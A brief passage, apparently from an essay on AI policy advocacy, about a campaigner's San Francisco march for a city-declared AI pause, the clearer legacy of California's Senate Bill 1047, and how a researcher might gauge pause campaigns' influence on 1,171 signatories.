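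After the essay, campaigners were following the executives' lead. In *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, Trazzi called a march in San Francisco because Amodei and Altman had asked for government intervention and the federal government had not responded. He wanted the city to declare an AI emergency and enforce a pause itself. The city does not appear to have done so.

Senate Bill 1047 has a much clearer legacy, because the same senator wrote its successor and anyone can compare the two texts. Evidence of the pause campaigns' influence would have to come from the people they may have persuaded. A researcher could ask the 1,171 signatories when they first favoured slowing down, and whether a letter, a protest or something they saw at work changed their minds.
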